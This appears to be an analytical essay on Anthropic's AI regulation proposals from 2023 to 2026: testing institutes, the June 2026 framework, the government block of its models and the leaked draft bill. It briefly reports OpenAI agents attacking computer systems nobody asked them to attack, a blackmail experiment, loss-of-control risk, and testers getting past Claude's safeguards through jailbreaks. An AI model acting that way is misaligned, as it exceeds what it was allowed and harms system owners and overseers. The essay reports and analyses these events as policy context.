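Anthropic may have responded warmly because the new mandates matched what Amodei already wanted. CAISI's tasks are close to what he asked the Senate for in 2023, and both put misuse for weapons and hacking first. He had also complained about the word "safety" before Lutnick's announcement, so he was not making excuses for a decision already taken.

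Evidence also supports the other explanation, that Anthropic adapted its language to preserve the institute under an administration hostile to regulation. The March submission opened with support for "America's dominance", and Clark presented CAISI to a committee on China largely as a way to examine Chinese models. Anthropic's 2025 requests for the institute left out bias, misinformation and privacy, which Amodei had included in 2023, and the company reduced the demand for compulsory tests to a conditional sentence.

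Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different parts of the message. Anthropic's concern with weapons and hacking was at least two years old, so it was not invented for Lutnick. DeepSeek's progress was also a real reason to talk more about China. The company's retreat from asking for binding rules looks more tactical. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Anthropic reported more evidence of danger, which should have strengthened the case for a law, yet it asked for less. It may have judged that demanding binding rules would endanger the voluntary programme. Amodei may also have come to prefer transparency rules as a first step, and the company kept pressing for those.

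Anthropic was willing to tell the administration things it did not want to hear, but it chose not to dispute the institute's name. Amodei attacked the moratorium on state laws while it was part of the president's bill. The company also criticised the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, and Clark raised the blackmail experiment when he could have discussed only Chinese models.

### Independence from the companies and from the White House

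Another concern is the movement of staff between Anthropic and its government testers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, later joined Anthropic. Collin Burns left Anthropic for CAISI and was its director for only four days. Officials who hope for a job at an AI company have a reason not to offend it, and competitors may doubt a report on their model by someone who used to work for a rival, though neither move proves that anyone softened a test.

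The best reply is that the government has few other places to recruit, because much of the expertise testers need is inside the companies. A ban on hiring from them would leave the institute with people who could not find a model's faults. The institute could instead keep former employees from testing their old company's models and publish its methods so that others could check its work. CAISI also depends less on any one developer now that it has agreements with five instead of two.

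Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic and the institutes each developed some of the tests and worked together. Sharing tests helps the testers find weak points quickly, but it conflicts with Clark's advice to keep the questions from developers. It would be sensible to cooperate on testing safeguards, where inside knowledge helps an attacker find holes, and to keep the tests of dangerous abilities secret.

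Anthropic's agreements with both governments complicate matters further. Amodei's October statement mentions a two-year, $200 million agreement with the US defence department, and Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name. A government that relies on a company's models has more reason to want them safe, but it also has more to lose if its own testers find them unsafe.

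Political control became the more pressing worry in late 2026. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Anthropic had asked in March 2025 for the institute to stay in the Commerce Department, while Amodei said he had no opinion on where the work was done. The company's position was safer because NIST's standing rests on technical measurement, whereas a White House office has political reasons to speed up one company's release or delay another's. Because the institute no longer published its research, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

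## The 2026 proposal to make testing compulsory

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again asked for binding rules. He wanted the law to require technical testing and auditing of frontier models, as it does for airplanes, and wrote that "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards. Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay.

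### Why Anthropic had settled for transparency laws

Amodei explained in the essay why Anthropic had asked for less in the meantime. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, Amodei wrote, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy.

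Anthropic therefore backed laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use these disclosures to write better rules.

After Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei was convinced that it was time for those rules. The model's hacking skills endangered banks, infrastructure and national security, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. Mythos Preview is strong evidence of the cyber danger, but it provides little evidence about whether testers are ready for the other risks. Testers can see whether an agent has broken into a test system, but there is still no settled method for measuring how much a model increases someone's ability to cause biological harm.

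Amodei does not mention in the essay that he asked the Senate for compulsory tests in 2023, or that he repeated the demand in November 2024. If nobody knew enough to write a good law in those years, his own requests were premature. He also writes that transparency laws "have felt like all that was possible", a political reason that fits the record better.

Amodei said more about the politics in a long post on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news article, translates in full. He called SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, a formative experience. He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of them detested it. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative structures and writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. The other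 companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published a letter of cautious support, and Amodei phoned the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway.

In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because it might have written the wrong requirements into law. So in 2024 he favoured regulation in principle but doubted the main bill on offer. He now believes that safety advocates pushed too strong a bill and so helped create the anti-regulation coalition that Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 fighting. This claim is hard to verify, and the failure of the amended compromise bill counts against it.

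### What the framework would require

Anthropic (2026) limited the framework to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

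The developer would first test its own models for each risk and publish a summary. It would publish further results whenever it released a clearly more capable model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then check this work, with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would also question the developer's staff and publish a review stating any disagreement. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best-rated ones at random. Licensed private organisations could serve as evaluators, though Anthropic thought that ideally a government agency would be able to as well.

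A government agency could step in on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders allowed in emergencies. Those orders would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

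The framework would change the government's role. In 2023 Amodei wanted national security officials to help run the tests. Under the framework, others could run them while officials made sure the evaluation was sound and acted on the findings. That suits a government with few testers. CAISI's $10 million a year is far below the minimum of $84 million recommended by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. But the framework would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment, which could be dangerous. If intelligence officials knew of a threat that a private evaluator had missed, the agency would have no ground to act on it.

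The comparison with airplanes is also inexact. An airliner of a new design needs the aviation authority's approval before it can carry passengers. Under the framework, a company could release a model without anyone's approval, and the agency would intervene only if it found one of the four problems. Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block a model, but Anthropic was less definite. It offered lawmakers "a range of options" and said they could start with a lighter one.

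Both went further than the other plans of that summer. President Trump's executive order of 2 June kept testing voluntary and created no licensing system. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step. OpenAI proposed making evaluation by CAISI compulsory, but without the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would do more of the testing than under Anthropic's, but would have much less power to act on the results.

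### The government blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the essay on 10 June. Two days later, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public only that week. The government relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes Stefanie Kam, a scholar in Singapore, who said the United States was "racing to use export controls to rein in frontier AI risks".

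A week into the block, the administration said that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, called this impossible. He argued that a model has to understand how code fails in order to write secure code, so Anthropic could satisfy the government only by making Fable worse at programming in general. He may have overstated this, since better filters can make an attack harder without removing the underlying skill. But government testers routinely got around Claude's safeguards in 2024, and a rule against every jailbreak would have kept that model off the market too. By September, Anthropic was releasing Mythos 5.1.

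The department used a power it already had, so Amodei's essay cannot have created it. The timing is still awkward for him, and critics could say that he invited the action by telling the government to block dangerous models. He had asked for a narrower power, limited to four risks and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under the framework, one jailbreak would not have been enough. The company or an evaluator would have had to find a significant risk of catastrophe after taking all the safeguards into account, and Anthropic could have challenged the decision in court.

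The block therefore supports his call for limits on officials' discretion, with one large reservation. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls against a model's release, an administration that found the new law too slow could avoid its limits by going back to export controls.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether release was the right time to test. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that companies are so eager to launch that any check before release is likely to be rushed. Unreleased models can also leak, or insiders can misuse them. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. The newsletter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticised both sides, because Anthropic had itself limited developers' use of Fable 5 to build competing language models. It predicted that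 businesses and governments would look for AI that nobody could switch off, which would put more of the technology beyond any testing law.

### Evaluators inside the company

By September, Amodei was most worried about how fast AI was progressing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

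His first remedy was to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. He gave the example of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. This addressed the problem he had raised in November 2024, that nobody verified companies' promises. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

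Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors, and evaluators had started work by November. The arrangement remained voluntary, so the company could end it.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

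In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let the evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

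The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on automated AI research.

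An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, which was only partly true. Anthropic had already listed court enforcement, which shocked some critics of the bill, as an option in June. But the draft did not meet Anthropic's June call for evaluator standards, or its condition that Congress override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

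Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the language on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for, and that they will take that as the starting point for compromise.

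In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and its provisions on state laws were too broad. He said he had not read the draft because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices, not a major push to pass a law. This is believable given that he spent weeks working on SB 1047, but it does not explain why his company told the press that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

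### The five principles of November

On 30 November, Amodei published his next outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. This partly addresses Toner's argument that waiting until release is too late. He still wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

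Anthropic's position changed considerably between June and November:

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed, or a government agency | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| What the government can stop | Release, and in extreme cases continued use | Release or use | Release, and training or use inside the company |
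| Grounds | Four listed violations | Imminent risk above a set number of casualties or amount of damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | The agency, or a court at its request | A federal court | The government, through a defined process |
| State laws | Remain unless the federal law is very strong | Overridden for frontier AI | Remain, with federal rules mainly as a minimum |

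The November entry on state laws comes from Amodei's December post, in 凤凰网's translation. In the same post he defended requiring officials to justify blocking a release, for instance to a court. He argued that agencies with unlimited power over releases often avoid disciplined procedure and may approve too much, while agencies that have to explain their decisions tend to be more rigorous. This is plausible, but he gave no example, and his favourite comparison, with aviation, counts against it. An aviation authority can refuse to certify an airplane without first suing the manufacturer, and the courts review its decision afterwards. An AI law modelled on this would make officials give reasons and still let them act quickly.

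Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because a single company that defected could endanger the public. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation the Democrats passed.

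### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a milder version of the argument. They saw the June proposals as partly a business strategy that would show investors that Anthropic led on safety and help it consolidate its advantages over competitors.

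Amodei replied that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune (2026). He said that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed down the frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting firms below a certain size. The framework's thresholds support his claim, since a start-up with modest revenue would have no obligations under it, while Anthropic would have to pay for evaluations and publish its risks.

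However, the exemption leaves a safety gap. In July, when Amodei denied wanting to ban open models, he called for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). A developer with little revenue and a research budget below $1 billion could build such a model and escape the framework entirely. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

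His reply also deals with only one kind of capture, in which large companies use costly rules to keep out small ones. An industry can also capture regulation by making the rules too weak to restrain anyone. The October draft can be criticised for this weakness, because developers could pay evaluators who had certified themselves, and judges would have to weigh the harm to the developer before stopping a model. Amodei's November principles would fix the first problem if Congress set real standards for the licences. Whether they fix the second depends on the administrative process, which he has not yet described in detail.
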